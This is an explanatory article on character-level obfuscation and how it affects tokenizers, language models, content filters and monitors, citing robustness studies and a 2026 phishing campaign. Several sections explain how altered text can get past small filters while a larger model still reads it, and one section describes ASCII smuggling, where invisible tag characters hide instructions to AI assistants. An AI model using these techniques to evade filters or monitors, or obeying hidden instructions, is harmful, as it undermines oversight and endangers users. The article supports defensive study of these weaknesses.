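# Character-level obfuscation and the robustness of content filters and monitors

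## How text becomes tokens, and why two readers can see different text

Character-level obfuscation is the practice of changing the characters of a text, but not its message, so that an automatic check misreads it. A sender may misspell a word, put spaces inside it, swap letters for look-alikes from another alphabet, add invisible characters, or write the whole message in a code. The practice is older than modern AI, but it has become more important because so much text now passes through machines on its way to a reader. Companies place filters (rules or trained classifiers that block text) before and after language models, the programs behind chatbots, and run monitors that check a model's input and output for signs of danger. These filters and monitors work only to the extent that they can interpret a text about as well as its intended reader can.

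Whether two readers see the same text depends a good deal on a step that users never see. Before text reaches a language model, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, usually words or parts of words, and replaces each token with a number. The model receives these numbers instead of letters. Two systems with different tokenizers get different numbers from the same sentence, while a person reading the screen sees only the shapes of the characters.

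### Characters, code points and bytes

Computers store text as numbers, and nearly all current software takes those numbers from one standard, Unicode. The Unicode Standard's *General Structure* chapter defines a code point as an integer in a range of 1,114,112 values. Version 18.0, released in September 2026, brought the number of code points assigned to characters to 172,808, according to the Unicode Blog (2026). By convention, people write code points in base 16 after "U+", so the Latin letter a is U+0061.

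Unicode assigns numbers, called code points, to characters and leaves their shapes, or glyphs, to font designers. Letters from different scripts therefore get different code points even where they look the same. The Cyrillic а, for example, is U+0430, and most fonts draw it exactly like the Latin one. A filter that searches for "bank" by exact comparison will not find the word if it is typed with the Cyrillic letter. An accented letter such as ä may also be encoded in two ways, either as one code point or as a plain a followed by a combining mark. Format characters have no visible shape but affect how neighbouring characters behave. Each of these features has a legitimate use, such as exchanging text with older systems, but together they mean that a reader cannot tell from the screen exactly which code points a file contains.

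Computers store and send code points as bytes, each of which has one of 256 values. The usual encoding, UTF-8, uses one to four bytes per code point. The Latin a takes one byte, the Cyrillic а two, a letter of the Devanagari script (used for Hindi) three, and most emoji four.

### How a tokenizer gets its vocabulary

A tokenizer needs a fixed list of tokens, its vocabulary. A list of whole words would never be complete, while a list of single characters would turn every text into a very long sequence of tokens. Most systems use a vocabulary between these extremes, most commonly built with byte-pair encoding (BPE), a 1994 compression method that *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) adapted to language.

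BPE starts from a list of words with their frequencies and splits each word into characters, plus a marker for the end of the word (written · here). It counts every pair of neighbouring symbols, joins the most frequent pair into a new symbol wherever it occurs, and counts again. Sennrich and colleagues demonstrate it on four words: "low" (5 occurrences), "lower" (2), "newest" (6) and "widest" (3). At the start, e is followed by s nine times, six in "newest" and three in "widest". Two other pairs also occur nine times, and the program breaks the tie by choosing the pair it found first. The first ten rounds go as follows.

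| Merge | Pair | Count | New symbol |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | e + s | 9 | es |
| 2 | es + t | 9 | est |
| 3 | est + · | 9 | est· |
| 4 | l + o | 7 | lo |
| 5 | lo + w | 7 | low |
| 6 | n + e | 6 | ne |
| 7 | ne + w | 6 | new |
| 8 | new + est· | 6 | newest· |
| 9 | low + · | 5 | low· |
| 10 | w + i | 3 | wi |

The vocabulary now holds 21 symbols, the original eleven and the ten new ones. To tokenize new text, the tokenizer splits it into characters and applies the merges in the same order. "Newest" becomes a single token. "Lowest", which was not in the training list, becomes low and est·, a sensible split that BPE produces without using any rules of grammar.

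If someone drops a letter and types "newst", the merges that build "est" no longer apply, and the word becomes four tokens instead of one: "new", "s", "t" and the end marker. A person hardly notices the typo, but a program that receives only token numbers gets four numbers that don't show any relation to the number for "newest". It has to have learned any connection from data. A typo that appears often enough can get its own token. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "teh", which a tokenizer trained on web pages is more likely to keep whole than one trained on edited prose.

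Most tokenizers also split the text at spaces before merging starts, and tokens cannot cross those boundaries. In such a system, "New York" can never be one token, however common it is, and if someone types a space into the middle of a word, the two halves cannot be merged into one token. The rules for this first split differ between tokenizers. For example, GPT-4's tokenizer breaks long numbers into groups of three digits, while others split them into single digits.

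The vocabulary in the toy example has no symbol for z, so the original form of BPE would treat it as unknown. Listing every character in advance would require a very large vocabulary. *Bit-level BPE* (2025) counts 97,680 code points for the main Chinese, Japanese and Korean ideographs and another 11,172 for Korean syllables. The usual remedy is to run BPE on bytes. The vocabulary starts with all 256 byte values, so any character without its own token can be broken down into bytes. A token can then be a fragment of a character, as *Neural Machine Translation with Byte-Level Subwords* (2019) points out, and no person would recognise that fragment as writing. OpenAI's GPT-2 made this design common in 2019, and *BrahmicTokenizer-131K* (2026) lists Llama 3's tokenizer, Mistral's Tekken and OpenAI's o200k_base as variants of it.

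In *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?*, Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026) ran 540 MB of public text in 33 languages through three recent tokenizers to measure how often current models fall back on bytes. For the tokenizer of Qwen3.8, an open Chinese model, they estimate that bytes from broken-up characters make up 0.15 to 0.27% of all tokens in a typical training mixture, though the share ranges from 0.003% in Russian web text to 45% in Amharic. The share depends as much on the tokenizer as on the language. On the same Hebrew pages, it was 0.22% for Qwen3.8, 12% for MiniMax-M3.1-Flash and 44% for MiniCPM5-2B, so one model receives the text mostly as words and word parts and another largely as fragments of letters.

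Zhang and colleagues also examined the list of numbers that each model stores for every token. Training moves these numbers away from their starting values, and in these models only the numbers for the 13 bytes that can never occur in valid UTF-8 were unchanged. All the other bytes therefore appeared many times in training. This does not prove that the models can interpret rare characters, but it does mean that they receive an odd symbol as bytes they were trained on, whereas some older designs receive no information about which symbol it was.

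WordPiece is the main example of such a design. The name originally referred to a way of learning a vocabulary. The survey *Between words and characters* (2021) describes it as much like BPE, except that it joins the pair that most improves the fit of a simple language model to the training text. The more important difference is how WordPiece splits words in BERT, Google's 2018 text model and the basis of many classifiers. It works through each word from the left and always takes the longest matching piece in the vocabulary. *Fast WordPiece Tokenization* (Song, Salcianu and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a vocabulary of six pieces: a, abcdx, ##b, ##c, ##cdy and ##dz, where ## marks a piece that continues a word. The string "abcdz" becomes a, ##b, ##c, ##dz. The string "abcz" cannot be finished because no piece covers its z, so WordPiece replaces the entire word with one "unknown"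 token, discarding the three letters it had already matched. A single character outside the vocabulary can therefore make a WordPiece classifier lose the whole word, whereas a byte-level model loses nothing.

Unigram, described in *Subword Regularization* (Kudo, 2018), works in the opposite direction, starting with far too many candidate pieces and removing them in rounds. It gives each piece a probability p and treats the pieces of a text as independent, so a sequence x₁, …, x_M has probability p(x₁) × p(x₂) × … × p(x_M). Each round estimates these probabilities, works out how much worse the vocabulary would fit the training text without each piece, and keeps the most useful pieces, say 80%, along with all single characters. To cut a new text, Unigram picks the most probable sequence of pieces. Characters that never appeared in the training text have no piece, so the designer must choose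 whether the tokenizer spells them in bytes or marks them as unknown. Many people encounter Unigram through SentencePiece, a software package that also offers BPE. Decoding in *SentencePiece* (2018) restores the normalised text, in which variant encodings have been rewritten into a standard form. Normalisation can remove a look-alike or an odd space before the text is cut, which helps a defender if the filter and the model both normalise the text but causes trouble if only one does.

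### One text, many token sequences

Leftover pieces such as es and ne stay in a BPE vocabulary after larger merges have swallowed them. As a result, the same text has several possible spellings in tokens. Steger, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, set this out formally. Let x be a string and V a vocabulary. The encoder τ turns strings into token sequences and the decoder κ turns token sequences back into strings, with κ(τ(x)) = x for every x. (For a tokenizer that normalises, x has to mean the normalised text.) The set of all token sequences that spell x is

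T(x) = { v : v₁ ∘ v₂ ∘ … ∘ vₘ = x },

where ∘ means writing one piece after another. The encoder always picks the same member of this set, τ(x), which is the canonical tokenization. Every other member is non-canonical.

Their example is the word "revolution" with a vocabulary of the 26 single letters plus re, ol, ution and revolution. The canonical tokenization is the single token (revolution). Others include (re, v, ol, ution) and (r, e, v, o, l, u, t, i, o, n). This vocabulary allows nine tokenizations, the whole word plus the eight made by keeping or splitting each of re, ol and ution. A larger vocabulary allows many more. A string of n characters has n − 1 places to cut, so it has up to 2ⁿ⁻¹ tokenizations. That is up to 512 for a ten-letter word and an astronomical number for a paragraph.

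All nine sequences spell the same word, but the eight non-canonical ones share no numbers with the canonical one. Ideally, a model would respond to a string the same way however it was split into tokens, a property that *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) calls tokenization invariance. Real models only approximate this, although Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *Broken Tokens?* that some come surprisingly close.

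Changing a text is different from changing how it is split into tokens. Anyone who can type can change the text, and the service's tokenizer will then produce the canonical tokenization of the new string. For example, "re volution" is one character longer than "revolution" and has its own canonical tokenization. Typing can't change how an unaltered text is split because, as Zheng and colleagues note, a BPE tokenizer always produces the same tokens for the same text. To give a model the unaltered "revolution" as (re, v, ol, ution), a person has to bypass the tokenizer and send token numbers directly, which requires a copy of the model or an interface that accepts numbers in place of text.

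The distinction affects what an experiment shows. Experiments in which unchanged text is split into unusual tokens help explain how models represent words, and they demonstrate a real risk for models that anyone can download. They provide little evidence about what a user can do to a hosted chatbot through its text box. An operator can prevent unusual splits with almost no overhead by accepting only text, or by decoding incoming tokens to a string and encoding it again. Steger and colleagues tested another option, training on varied splits. Changed text has no remedy this simple, because people often change text for innocent reasons.

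Checking whether a token sequence is canonical is also easy, at least for BPE. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025) proves that a sequence is canonical exactly when every pair of neighbouring tokens in it is. But a failed check is weak evidence that a model's output was tampered with, because models choose tokens one at a time and sometimes produce non-canonical sequences on their own. *Tokenization Multiplicity Leads to Arbitrary Price Variation in LLM-as-a-service* (2025) proves for BPE, WordPiece and Unigram that no later token can make such a sequence canonical again, which would explain why longer outputs are more often non-canonical. A monitor that works on text rather than on the model's token IDs avoids this problem, because decoding discards the token boundaries.

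### The gap between checker and reader

A message to a chatbot typically passes through an input filter before it reaches the model, and the model's answer passes an output check before anyone sees it. On a social network, a message passes through a filter and then reaches a human reader. Each stage works with a different representation of the text. A keyword rule compares code points, a classifier and a language model each split the text into different tokens, and a person sees glyphs.

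Suppose a sender writes a message m in an altered form x′. Evasion succeeds when the intended reader, here the model, can recover m from x′ and the checker cannot. If both can recover it, the alteration has not helped the sender. If neither can, the result is a comprehension failure, which the model's reply will usually reveal. If only the checker can, the filter blocks text that could have done no harm. A count of how often altered text gets past a filter is therefore incomplete without a measure of how much meaning the reader can still recover, since an alteration heavy enough to defeat a good filter may well make the text unintelligible to the model too.

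A defender who blocked any text that looks unusual would also block ordinary writing. According to figures from Zhang and colleagues, almost half the tokens that Qwen3.8's tokenizer produces from ordinary Amharic are bytes from broken-up characters, so a filter that treated such bytes as suspicious would flag practically everything written in Amharic. Typos and emoji cause the same problem on a smaller scale.

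People exploited this gap long before chatbots. Senders of junk email misspelled drug names and broke up words with punctuation, because many filters judged a message by its words and treated a misspelled word as a new one. Trained classifiers for hate speech on social networks had the same weakness. Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues (2018), in *All You Need is "Love"*, rebuilt seven detectors from earlier research and found all of them brittle against small changes to the text, though those that read characters held up better than those that read whole words. In both cases the intended readers were people, who are very good at reading damaged text. With language models, the reader is a machine, which may immediately decode a scheme that would take a person an hour but stumble over a substitution that a person cannot see. A model can also be the sender, when it writes something that a monitor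 has to read.

The alterations fall into five families.

| Family | What changes | Why a check can miss it | What a human reader sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misspelling | Letters within a word | Rare or unknown tokens take the place of a familiar one | A typo |
| Splitting | Spaces or punctuation in and between words | Word boundaries move, and tokens rarely cross them | Oddly spaced but readable text |
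| Look-alikes | Code points, while the shapes stay nearly the same | Exact comparison fails and familiar tokens break up | Little or nothing unusual |
| Invisible characters | Extra code points with no shape | The stored string differs from the visible one | Nothing unusual |
| Encodings and ciphers | Every character, by a fixed rule | No familiar word is left | Gibberish, without a tool or the key |

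Real messages often mix these, and the categories overlap. For example, a digit in place of a letter is partly a misspelling and partly a look-alike.

Invisible characters can break up a visible word, and they can also carry a message that software reads but a person never sees. Someone who looks over the text before passing it to a model will miss that message. Unicode 18.0 added advice on making one kind of invisible character, the variation selector, visible when it appears where it should not. Variation selectors normally choose between alternative shapes of the character before them, but the Unicode Blog says the advice was added because research has shown how sequences of them can be used to attack AI applications.

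## How language models read misspelled, split and noisy text

A language model learns almost entirely from canonical tokenizations. During training, it sees "revolution" as a single token and hardly ever as ten one-letter tokens. Small models struggle with such unusual tokenizations, as one would expect, but larger models often read them well. The designer of a filter therefore has to assume that the model behind it can read most damaged text that a person can read, and some that a person can't.

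### The same text in unfamiliar pieces

The cleanest way to test this is to change only how the text is split into tokens. Zheng and colleagues tested three open models on 20 benchmarks. Each model had seven or eight billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, and the usual measure of its size). They bypassed the tokenizer and supplied each question in two non-canonical forms. One split the canonical tokens further at random, and the other gave every character its own token. The table shows each model's results on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers dozens of subjects, and the average share of its normal score that it kept over all 20 benchmarks.

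| Model | MMLU score, canonical tokens | Points lost, random cuts | Points lost, single characters | Score kept over 20 benchmarks, random cuts / single characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 71.7 | 3.7 | 7.3 | 93.4% / 90.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.2 | 11.6 | 24.0 | 87.7% / 79.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 59.5 | 16.3 | 29.1 | 73.1% / 62.0% |

When MMLU questions were split into single characters, OLMo-2 scored 30.4%, not far above the roughly 25% expected from guessing among four options, while Qwen-2.5 lost only a tenth of its score. The three models are about the same size, so something in their training must matter a great deal.

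Splitting text in unusual ways can even improve a model's accuracy. Llama-3.1 picked the right description of computer code 82.9% of the time when it received the code as single characters, up from 68.6% with the usual splitting. Its accuracy on sums with ten-digit numbers rose from 36.5% to 70.2% when Zheng and colleagues grouped the digits in threes from the right, as commas do in written numbers, instead of from the left.

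Language models may learn how their tokens are spelled because this helps them predict text, according to earlier research cited by Zheng and colleagues. Closely related words often share no tokens. GPT-2's tokenizer, for example, keeps "dictionary" whole but splits "dictionaries" into "diction" and "aries". A model that has learned the spelling of these tokens can relate the two words. This explanation is plausible, but the experiments with unusual tokenizations do not test it.

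Fluent answers to oddly split text appear to come from instruction training. A base model, trained only to continue text, replied to questions split into single characters with strings such as "Yoou" and "haviin". Yet when Zheng and colleagues asked the base version of Llama-3.1-8B to repeat a word and correct any typos, it got 90.8% right, against 92.0% for the instruction-trained version. Both versions performed near chance at telling an oddly split word from a real misspelling. The most likely explanation is that the base model recognises the words, treats the odd splits as typos and continues in the same style, whereas instruction training makes a model answer in clean prose whatever the question looks like. A garbled reply from a base model is therefore poor evidence that it failed to understand the question.

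### Noise inside the text

Users of a hosted model can change the characters in their text, but they can't choose how it is split into tokens. *Understanding the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbation* (Zhuo, Ning and colleagues, 2025) tests how much character-level change models tolerate, using GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems. One proposed use is protecting online exams with invisible noise, which would leave a question looking normal to students but make it hard for a chatbot to read.

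The first test used single-character tokens, which again lowered the scores of large models only slightly. Qwen3-32B fell from 95.6% to 93.0%, while the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B fell from 58.9% to 24.0%.

They then damaged the text itself with typos, shuffling and invisible noise. Each word affected by typos gets a deletion, a substitution, a swap and an insertion, which is much heavier damage than a hurried typist produces. Shuffling puts all the letters of a word in random order. Typos and shuffling leave the numbers in the problem intact. The invisible noise consists of variation selectors placed after every visible character, including digits and spaces. The table gives the percentage of problems solved. DeepSeek-Reasoner and DeepSeek-Chat are the same underlying model with and without step-by-step reasoning.

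| Model | Clean text | Typos in 30% of words | Typos in all words | All words shuffled | One invisible character per visible one | Three invisible characters per visible one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 94.4 | 74.8 | 16.0 | 90.4 | 88.5 | 70.6 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 96.3 | 69.0 | 11.9 | 82.6 | 82.2 | 32.8 |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning | 95.6 | 61.6 | 2.7 | 38.4 | 57.5 | 2.2 |
| Qwen3-30B, no reasoning | 94.1 | 48.2 | 1.1 | 40.7 | 43.4 | 2.6 |
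| Llama-3.1-70B | 93.6 | 62.5 | 6.9 | 35.8 | 10.0 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, no reasoning | 93.2 | 45.9 | 2.0 | 14.0 | 18.8 | 0.7 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, no reasoning | 59.0 | 17.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

Text alterations rank differently in difficulty for language models than for people. Few people could get through a problem in which the letters of every word are shuffled, but this lowered DeepSeek-Reasoner's score by only four points. Invisible noise, which people don't notice, lowered every model's score, and at the higher dose most models scored almost zero. All the models failed when every word contained heavy typos. Deletions and substitutions remove information that no reader can recover from the word alone, whereas shuffling keeps all the letters. None of the four typing errors by itself lowered Qwen3-30B's score by more than 40 points, but together they reduced it to about 1%.

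Accuracy also depends on how varied the invisible characters are and how long the text is. In one setting, Qwen3-30B solved 67.1% of the problems when the noise was a single repeated character, and 2.2% when it varied among 256 characters. Zhuo and colleagues put an irrelevant story about an arcade game before each problem and added one invisible character per visible one throughout. The same model's accuracy was 43.4% without the story and fell to 37.0%, 28.9% and finally 5.2% as the story grew longer. Results on short exam questions may therefore overstate how well a model reads long documents with the same kind of noise.

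When Zhuo and colleagues added one capital A per letter as visible noise, the model's accuracy dropped to 3.2%, lower than when they added two. The tokenizer had merged many of the As with neighbouring letters into single tokens, which hid the original letters. When every character was forced into its own token, one A per letter no longer hurt accuracy more than two.

### How fragments become words again

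The best-supported explanation for all this is that models put the words back together in their early layers, the first of the many processing steps that an input passes through. At each layer a model holds a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, gave three models text in single characters and compared each hidden state with the numbers that the model stores for its ordinary tokens, keeping the five best matches. Let T be the set of tokens the text would normally consist of, and P(ℓ) the set of all matches found at layer ℓ. The recovery score

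R(ℓ) = |T ∩ P(ℓ)| / |T|

is the share of the normal tokens that reappear inside the model. At its best layer, Gemma-2-9B recovered 96 to 97% of them, Llama-3.2-3B 56 to 71% and Qwen2.5-7B 51 to 55%, depending on the benchmark.

A word can be present in the hidden states without the model making any use of it, so Yang and colleagues intervened. They took the direction w that stands for a word and subtracted it from the hidden states h of that word's letters:

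h ← h − ⟨h, w⟩w.

Accuracy fell sharply when they began deleting the word's identity in the early layers, and hardly at all when they began in the late ones. This difference is more informative than the drop itself, because deleting a word's identity would probably do harm however the model had arrived at it. They also blocked attention (the mechanism by which one token's hidden state takes in information from others) between letters of the same word. Blocking it in the early layers lowered both the recovery score and accuracy. Together these interventions are good causal evidence that the model combines information from a word's letters early on to form something close to the ordinary token, which the rest of the model then uses.

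The score doesn't explain why some models are more robust than others. Qwen2.5-7B recovered only about half the tokens and lost 2.3 points on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, while Llama-3.2-3B recovered 70% and lost 35.8. Within the Qwen2.5 family, however, larger models lost fewer points and recovered more words in their early layers. The models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters lost 24.5, 6.7 and 2.3 points. Yang and colleagues did not identify the exact circuits responsible for recovering words.

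Something similar seems to happen with scrambled words. In *Word Form Matters*, Wei, Gao and colleagues (2025) scrambled the middle letters of long words and measured how closely the hidden state at the end of each scrambled word resembled that of the intact word. In Llama models of 1, 3 and 70 billion parameters, the two states started out unrelated and grew more alike from layer to layer. The states for lightly scrambled words ended up almost identical to those for the originals, while those for fully scrambled words got about halfway there. Removing the rest of the sentence made hardly any difference, so the models must have worked mainly from the letters. Certain attention heads (the parallel units that carry out attention) concentrated on the fragments of the word, and more of them did so as the scrambling got worse. This is only a correlation, because Wei and colleagues did not test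 the effect of switching those heads off.

### Attention to the right characters

Models may also cope with noise by attending to the informative characters and skipping the rest, but the evidence for this is thin. Zhuo and colleagues show an attention map from Qwen3-14B in which some heads attend mostly to the visible characters. The text had three invisible characters per visible one, and the model solved 0.3% of the problems in that condition, so attending to the visible characters was evidently not enough. They also suggest, but did not test, that models read shuffled words well because the usual way of encoding positions gives neighbouring tokens similar codes, which keeps the letters of a word together as a group.

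In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put one wrong or swapped character into 10% of the words and found that the resulting fragments drew more than their share of attention. Reducing that attention lowered accuracy, by up to 31 points on GSM8K, apparently because the model needs the fragments to work out what the words were. They also copied parts of a run on clean text into a run on damaged text. Copying only the clean attention pattern lowered accuracy in all four models, clearly so in three. Copying only the clean tokens' content clearly improved accuracy in just one model, but copying both recovered 45 to 71% of the loss in three of the four. The margins of error are wide, with 100 questions per condition, but the results are consistent with attention helping only when the content it points to is intact.

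How much a typo hurts depends largely on where it falls. On problems it had solved in clean form, a model failed 77% of the time when a swap hit a number and 33% otherwise. Damage to the sentences needed for the answer lowered scores by 21 points, while equal damage to irrelevant sentences lowered them by 2.5. These results are compatible with Wei and colleagues' finding that context does little to restore a single word. A reader can miss a word and still get the answer from the rest of the passage, but a quantity usually appears only once, and a wrong digit looks as normal as the right one.

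Keyboard errors lowered scores consistently in Zhu and colleagues' experiments, but the size of the drop varied widely. With the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model, benchmark and error rate, the score fell by 18 points in their main results, 5 in a second experiment and 38 in a third, on different sets of questions. A single figure from any of these experiments is therefore a poor guide to how much a given typo rate will lower scores.

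Attempts to repair damaged text had mixed results, which matters to anyone considering cleaning text before checking it. A spell-checker recovered 30% of the lost performance in one of four conditions and made performance worse in two. When an 8-billion-parameter model rewrote its own input first, its accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, dropped from 73% to 13%, because the model changed parts of the passage that the question depended on. A purpose-built detector found most of the damaged words, but the matching corrector restored the right word only 67 to 70% of the time.

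### Writing the problem out again

Models that answer at length can also write out a clean version of the problem before solving it. Zhuo and colleagues tested Qwen3-30B on problems with one invisible character for every visible one. In non-reasoning mode, the model wrote out the problem correctly in 22% of cases, and 93% of its answers in those cases were right. It wrote out a faulty version in 45% of cases, and 28% of those answers were right. When it didn't rewrite the problem, 33% of its answers were right.

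These figures alone don't show that rewriting helps, since a problem the model can read well is easier both to copy and to solve. Stronger evidence comes from changing the prompt. When the prompt explained that the text contained meaningless invisible characters and asked the model to remove them, accuracy rose from 43.4% to 66.0%, and a worked example brought it to 78.8%. (The paper's text attributes the 78.8% to the reasoning mode, but its tables list it under the mode without reasoning, and the breakdown of answers agrees with the tables.) Llama-3.1-70B, which almost never rewrote a problem unprompted, went from 10.0% to 50.8% with an example. But the prompts also told the model what was wrong with the text, which may explain part of the gain.

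For visibly damaged text, Zhuo and colleagues compared telling a model to rewrite the text with telling it not to. Rewriting raised scores by seven to nine points on problems with 30 to 70% of the words shuffled, but it made no consistent difference on typos and didn't help when every word was shuffled. A model seems to gain from rewriting only when it can already read most of the text. Rewriting also can't be how the model recognises single words, because it writes "the" as one token instead of copying out t, h and e, so it has already recovered the word by then. Rewriting then gives it a clean sentence to reason from.

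### Tests on newer models

Most of these experiments used open models, partly because interventions need access to a model's internals. Two studies from 2026 include leading commercial systems, tested only through their answers, and neither found that scale had solved the problem. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) applied a range of harmless changes to six multiple-choice benchmarks and recorded, for each benchmark, the worst result among the word-level changes, which include typos, extra spaces, and split or merged words. On average, scores fell by 6.5 points for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 9.3 for OpenAI's GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. Open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters lost between 7.1 and 9.4 points. These are worst cases, though, and typos alone lowered Opus 4.5's score on MMLU by only about 2%.

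Zhu and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 on four benchmarks with errors in 10% of the words. Without reasoning, it lost 9.3 points to keyboard errors and 5.0 to swapped letters. With high reasoning, it lost 14.7 and 8.7. They suggest that a long chain of reasoning builds on an early misreading instead of correcting it. They used only 100 questions per benchmark, so the results raise doubt that reasoning helps with noisy text but don't rule it out.

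In other tests, step-by-step reasoning helped. It slightly reduced Opus 4.5's average loss in Romanou and colleagues' tests, from 2.79 to 2.38 points. In Zhuo and colleagues' tests, the reasoning modes did better on most kinds of damage, and under heavy invisible noise DeepSeek scored 70.6% with reasoning and 32.8% without. But Qwen3-235B did worse with reasoning when every word was shuffled, scoring 58.0% against 71.6% without. One difference between the studies is that Zhuo and colleagues' typos left numbers intact, and reasoning can't restore a corrupted number. That can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5.4's reasoning mode lost most to keyboard errors on a benchmark about everyday situations, where numbers hardly matter.

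### The gap between a large model and a small filter

Filters have to run on every message, so operators prefer to use small models, which are also the most affected by damaged text. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) tests models that return a decision instead of a written answer, so they resemble filters more closely than models solving maths problems do. With typos in 20% of the characters, a model with 0.8 billion parameters changed 16.0% of its decisions, compared with 8.0% for a model with 4 billion and 6.0% for one with 9 billion. But on descriptions of medical cases, which contain several clues to the same conclusion, the smallest model changed at most 3% of its decisions.

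That last result is a reason not to read the GSM8K figures as a direct measure of the gap. Solving a maths problem requires every number, but a filter only has to identify what a message is about, which may be possible even when the text is too damaged for a correct calculation. The model behind the filter may also interpret a request well enough to respond while getting details wrong. Evidence on jailbreaks is needed to judge how far this holds for harmful requests.

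Scale tends to widen the gap between a model and its filter when only the model is large. A large model can reassemble words that a small filter misses, and the difference is greatest for shuffled letters and invisible noise, where the text still contains the information needed to recover the words. Reasoning has a less certain effect, but where it helps, it probably helps the model more than the filter, because a model that writes a long answer has room to restore the message first, while a classifier outputs only a single label.

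A model's size is still only a rough guide to how well it handles typos. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) compares 41 open models at working out what a user wants. In a single run of 500 messages, typos lowered accuracy by 1.3 points for Qwen2.5-7B, 6.9 for Llama-3.1-8B, 11.7 for Qwen2-7B and 25.9 for a 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek's reasoning. Qwen2-7B had the highest accuracy of all on clean text. An operator who chooses a filter by its accuracy on clean text could easily pick one that handles damaged text badly, and would find out only by testing it on such text.

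## Look-alike and invisible characters, and what normalisation can remove

Normalisation uses fixed rules to undo some alterations before the text reaches a filter. It can easily replace a full-width letter with an ordinary one or delete an invisible character, but it cannot restore a letter that a typist left out. How well it works depends on which characters the sender used and where in the system it is applied. It can also damage text, though rarely text in plain English.

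### Why Unicode contains these characters

Many homoglyphs (characters that look like others but have different code points) come from scripts with a shared history. Latin B, Greek Β and Cyrillic В look the same, but their lowercase forms are b, β and в. If the three capitals shared one code point, a program could not tell which lowercase letter to convert it to. Other look-alikes, such as Latin letters as wide as a Chinese character (full-width letters), are variants that Unicode took over from older character sets so that software could convert files to Unicode and back without losing anything. Unicode also has bold and script alphabets for mathematics, because a bold H and a script H may stand for different things in the same formula.

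Invisible characters mostly control layout. The table lists the main kinds and their ordinary uses, largely following the Unicode Consortium's *Special Areas and Format Characters*.

| Character | What it tells software | Where ordinary text uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-width space | A line may break here | Thai, Khmer and other scripts without visible spaces between words |
| Zero-width joiner and non-joiner | Connect the neighbouring letters, or keep them apart | Persian, Malayalam, Sinhala |
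| Soft hyphen | Hyphenate here if the line runs out | Long words in narrow columns |
| Direction controls | Which way the surrounding text runs | Arabic or Hebrew mixed with Latin text |
| Variation selectors | Which shape of the preceding character to draw | Mongolian, Chinese characters, emoji |
| Tag characters | Which region's flag to draw | The flags of England, Scotland and Wales |

Unicode introduced tag characters to label the language of a passage, so the set mirrors the letters, digits and punctuation of an English keyboard. The labels turned out to be complicated and unnecessary, and from version 5.1 the standard advised against using them. Version 9.0 repurposed the characters for emoji. The Welsh flag, for example, is encoded as a black flag followed by invisible tags for the letters g, b, w, l and s, and a closing tag.

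### Breaking up words and hiding text

The simpler abuse is to insert an invisible character into a word so that an exact search misses it. Microsoft's *Trend spotting email techniques* (2021) describes several email campaigns that broke up keywords this way.

Invisible characters can also spell out whole sentences, because tag characters correspond to the characters on a keyboard. Security researchers call this ASCII smuggling, after the old standard for keyboard characters. It is a form of steganography (hiding a message inside text that looks innocent). The usual target is an AI assistant that reads emails or web pages on someone's behalf, and that may then follow instructions the person never saw. The general name for planting instructions in material that a model reads is prompt injection.

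The two abuses need different defences. When invisible characters break up a word, the filter only has to delete them and check the remaining text. When they encode a hidden message, deleting them removes the message before the filter can check it. If the model then receives the original text, it also receives the unchecked message. A defence against hidden text therefore has to delete the characters from the model's input too, or decode them and check the message.

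Direction controls can also make a screen display characters in a different order from how the computer stores them, so that a person and a filter read the same letters in a different sequence.

### A phishing campaign with invisible characters

In February 2026, a character known for its use in hidden messages was widely used simply to break up words. Microsoft (2026) had written a search rule for emails containing tag characters, to find hidden instructions to AI assistants. The first version also matched harmless emails that contained the English, Scottish or Welsh flag emoji. After Microsoft excluded the flags, most remaining matches were also harmless, such as leftovers from security software and researchers' tests.

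The rule matched about 21,000 messages on 8 February and more than 1.3 million the next day. Most of them offered business loans and credit lines, and the ones Microsoft sampled contained no hidden instructions. The sender had put a single invisible tag character inside words, for example between "fun" and "ding" in "funding", so that a program searching for those words would not find them.

Volume peaked at 2.37 million messages on 26 February. It stayed high on weekdays for about three months, nearly stopped every weekend, and fell sharply after 15 May. The wider campaign began before the sender adopted the tag characters and continued after the sender dropped them. Most of the mail went out through ActiveCampaign, a legitimate marketing platform, which may have made it look more like normal advertising.

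The trick seems to have achieved little against Microsoft's own filters. Over 99% of the messages triggered checks that did not depend on detecting the tag characters. Some of these checks assessed the reputation of the sender, the sending address and the links. Others searched for signs of brand impersonation or classified the message with trained models. The filters can also take a picture of a message and read the words from it, so that they work from what the recipient would see.

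That figure comes from a vendor describing its own product. One per cent of the peak day's volume is 23,700 messages, and Microsoft does not say how many reached an inbox. It also did not compare these messages with identical ones without the tag characters, so there is no way to tell whether the characters helped the sender. ActiveCampaign made that comparison on its own moderation system and said that messages with and without invisible characters received the same verdicts.

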